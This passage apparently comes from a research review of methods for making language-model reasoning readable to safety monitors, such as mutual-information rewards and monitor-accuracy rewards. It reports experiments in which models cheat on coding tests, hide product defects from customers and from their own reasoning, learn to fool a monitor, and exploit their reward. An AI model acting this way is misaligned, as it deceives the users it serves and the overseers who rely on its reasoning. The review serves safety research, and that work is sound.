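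When the team counted only problems on which both the starting and trained models cheated, recall was still 37.8% for the trained model, compared with less than 2% for the starting model. This suggests that recall didn't rise just because the drop in cheating left only the cases that were easiest to detect.

This experiment is a weak test of swapping readers because the monitor was the model from which the writer was trained. A third experiment used a monitor from another model family, Qwen3-32B. The writer, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from invented documents to hide product defects from customers and to keep this out of its reasoning. With the mutual information reward and the penalty, it denied the defect in 24.5% of questions about real defects, down from 55.6%. The monitor's recall on the remaining denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%, compared with 38.8% for the length control.

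In a fourth experiment, the team did not deliberately damage the reasoning. They trained a 7B model on harmful requests and asked monitors to predict from part of its reasoning whether its answer would be safe. On the HarmBench test, balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2% for GPT-4.1-nano and from 63.8% to 74.6% for a Qwen monitor, where guessing would give 50%. The reasoning became shorter, but the length control made both monitors worse. A code known only to the writer would not explain why monitors from outside its model family improved.

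### Whether the writer just states its answer

Reasoning that repeats the coming output also predicts it well, so the reward could encourage answer leakage. On 50 science problems, Anwar and colleagues replaced the trained writer's reasoning with its final answer and recalculated the reward. The original reasoning scored 100.1, the answer alone 102.7, and the reasoning with the answer added 105.1. Dropping the reasoning would therefore raise the writer's reward very little, but nothing in the reward discourages it. The team suggests that the writer keeps reasoning because of its original training, and perhaps also because of the penalty.

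Those habits may be less reliable when a model is told how its reward works. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B during training that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. Estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter, from 0.051 to 0.064, though the team does not consider the difference meaningful. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of chains.

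Copying also became common in the programming experiment, where 34.7% of the trained writer's chains contained copied parts of the program. Deleting the copies lowered the monitor's recall only from 37.4% to 35.6%. The monitor caught 223 of the 816 cheating programs whose chains had no copies to delete (27%) and, by subtraction, 146 of the other 207 (71%). Since deletion made so little difference, the chains with copies probably revealed more about the cheating in other ways too.

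The team left the product-defect experiment out of these checks because its answers were single words. Many of the published chains from the trained model end by stating the final answer, which may account for part of the 93.1% recall. Stating the answer helps a monitor that sees only the reasoning, but a monitor that also sees the output would benefit only from an explanation of why the model chose it.

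### Rewarding the accuracy of a named monitor

A more direct approach is to choose a monitor and reward the writer when that monitor judges it correctly, rather than when the monitor approves. When Anwar and colleagues added a reward for looking innocent, their programming model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. Kirchner and colleagues had also found no clear benefit to people from rewarding a writer for convincing a reader.

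Results for accuracy rewards are mixed. Anwar and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under pressure*, found limited and inconsistent gains from one, and suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives the writer little information about how to change its reasoning. In a more encouraging earlier test, Anwar and colleagues gave the writer +1 when a fixed monitor's verdict was correct and −1 when it was wrong, alongside its other rewards. On two of three tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did with the mutual information reward.

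Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, used a more detailed reward. They added something to each prompt that might sway the answer, such as a hint or pressure to deceive. A frozen Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters then judged separately whether the output went the way the addition pushed and whether the reasoning openly gave the addition as the cause. The writer received +4 if both were true, −2 if only one was, and 0 if neither was.

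The result is hard to measure because a model may give the suggested answer even without the hint. Suppose it does so 85% of the time with the hint and 25% without. The hint then caused at least (85 − 25)/85, or 71%, of the suggested answers. If a monitor flags 60% of all the suggested answers, it could have caught anywhere from 43% to 85% of those the hint caused (its recall), depending on which ones it flagged. Fu and colleagues multiply recall by the share of unaffected answers that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The table shows this score, using the upper limit for recall, before and after training with the reward.

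| Writer | Qwen3-32B as monitor | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.1 → 71.9 | 60.4 → 65.4 | 75.9 → 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 → 70.9 | 59.5 → 65.3 | 73.5 → 74.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 43.3 → 63.7 | 48.1 → 57.3 | 45.8 → 76.3 |

All nine scores rose, although none of these three monitors supplied the reward. They also rose with the lower limit for recall, though in one case by only 0.07 points. A reward from one monitor can therefore help other monitors, including models from different families. But the monitor's verdicts may not have been essential. The team also trained each writer on reasoning from a copy of itself instructed to explain the hint's role. This raised all nine scores too and beat the monitor-based reward in four of the nine cases, though the amounts of training and tuning differed.

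The reward makes it easier to see when pressure has influenced a writer, but it could also make the writer easier to influence. A writer gets +4 if it gives in to pressure to deceive and admits this in its reasoning, and nothing if it ignores the pressure. The team did not test writers that were trying to evade a monitor, or check whether people could follow the reasoning.

### Whether to put a particular reader in the reward

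The main reason to name a reader is that the writer is a poor judge of its own clarity. The equations experiment showed that reasoning can score very well on mutual information even when only the writer can understand it. Naming the reader's task also keeps the reward focused on relevant information. Fu and colleagues object that mutual information can reward details unrelated to what a monitor is looking for. For instance, a chain of thought could earn more reward by revealing a program's variable names without indicating whether the program cheats.

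To reward a model for a monitor's accuracy, developers must know the right verdict during training. They can't supply verdicts for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, and Anwar and colleagues consider finding such misbehaviour a large part of the value of reading a model's reasoning. Training with one fixed monitor may also teach the model that monitor's habits or how to evade it.

As a compromise, Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the mutual information formula but calculating the probabilities with another model, such as the monitor. This would still need no labels, and a code that the other model couldn't read would get little reward. They have not tried it, and they expect it to make estimation and training harder. It would also bring back the risk of fitting the text to one reader. Using a varied group of scoring models might reduce that risk, as averaging over many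 listeners did in the picture game of Wang and colleagues.

The experiments so far don't settle whether a model should score its own reasoning or a separate model should score it. Both kinds of reward helped monitors not used in training, and they performed about equally on two tasks in the most direct comparison, in the earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues. A separate scoring model looks safer when the model being trained has a reason to hide its reasoning, because self-scoring has rewarded unreadable text in that situation.

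### What ordinary training does to monitorability

Monitorability can improve somewhat even when training doesn't reward it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers, rewarding only success and correct formatting. They then scored how well a monitor could detect the influence of hints and similar additions. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly didn't flag. The table gives the change in this score, averaged over the two models.

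| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Each early figure is the best result in that period, so chance probably inflates it somewhat. Still, the type of data clearly mattered. Adding a later stage of instruction-following data to the mixture that had none raised Qwen3-4B's best score from 0.542 to 0.639. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor.

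Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the reasoning. A model can therefore become easier to monitor on these tests even if its reasoning has no more influence on what it does.

This makes the results of Fu and colleagues harder to interpret, because they compared each trained writer only with its starting model. Some of the gain could come from practice on the new prompts, regardless of the reward. Training a second copy on the same prompts with a reward for correct answers alone would show how much the monitor's verdicts added.
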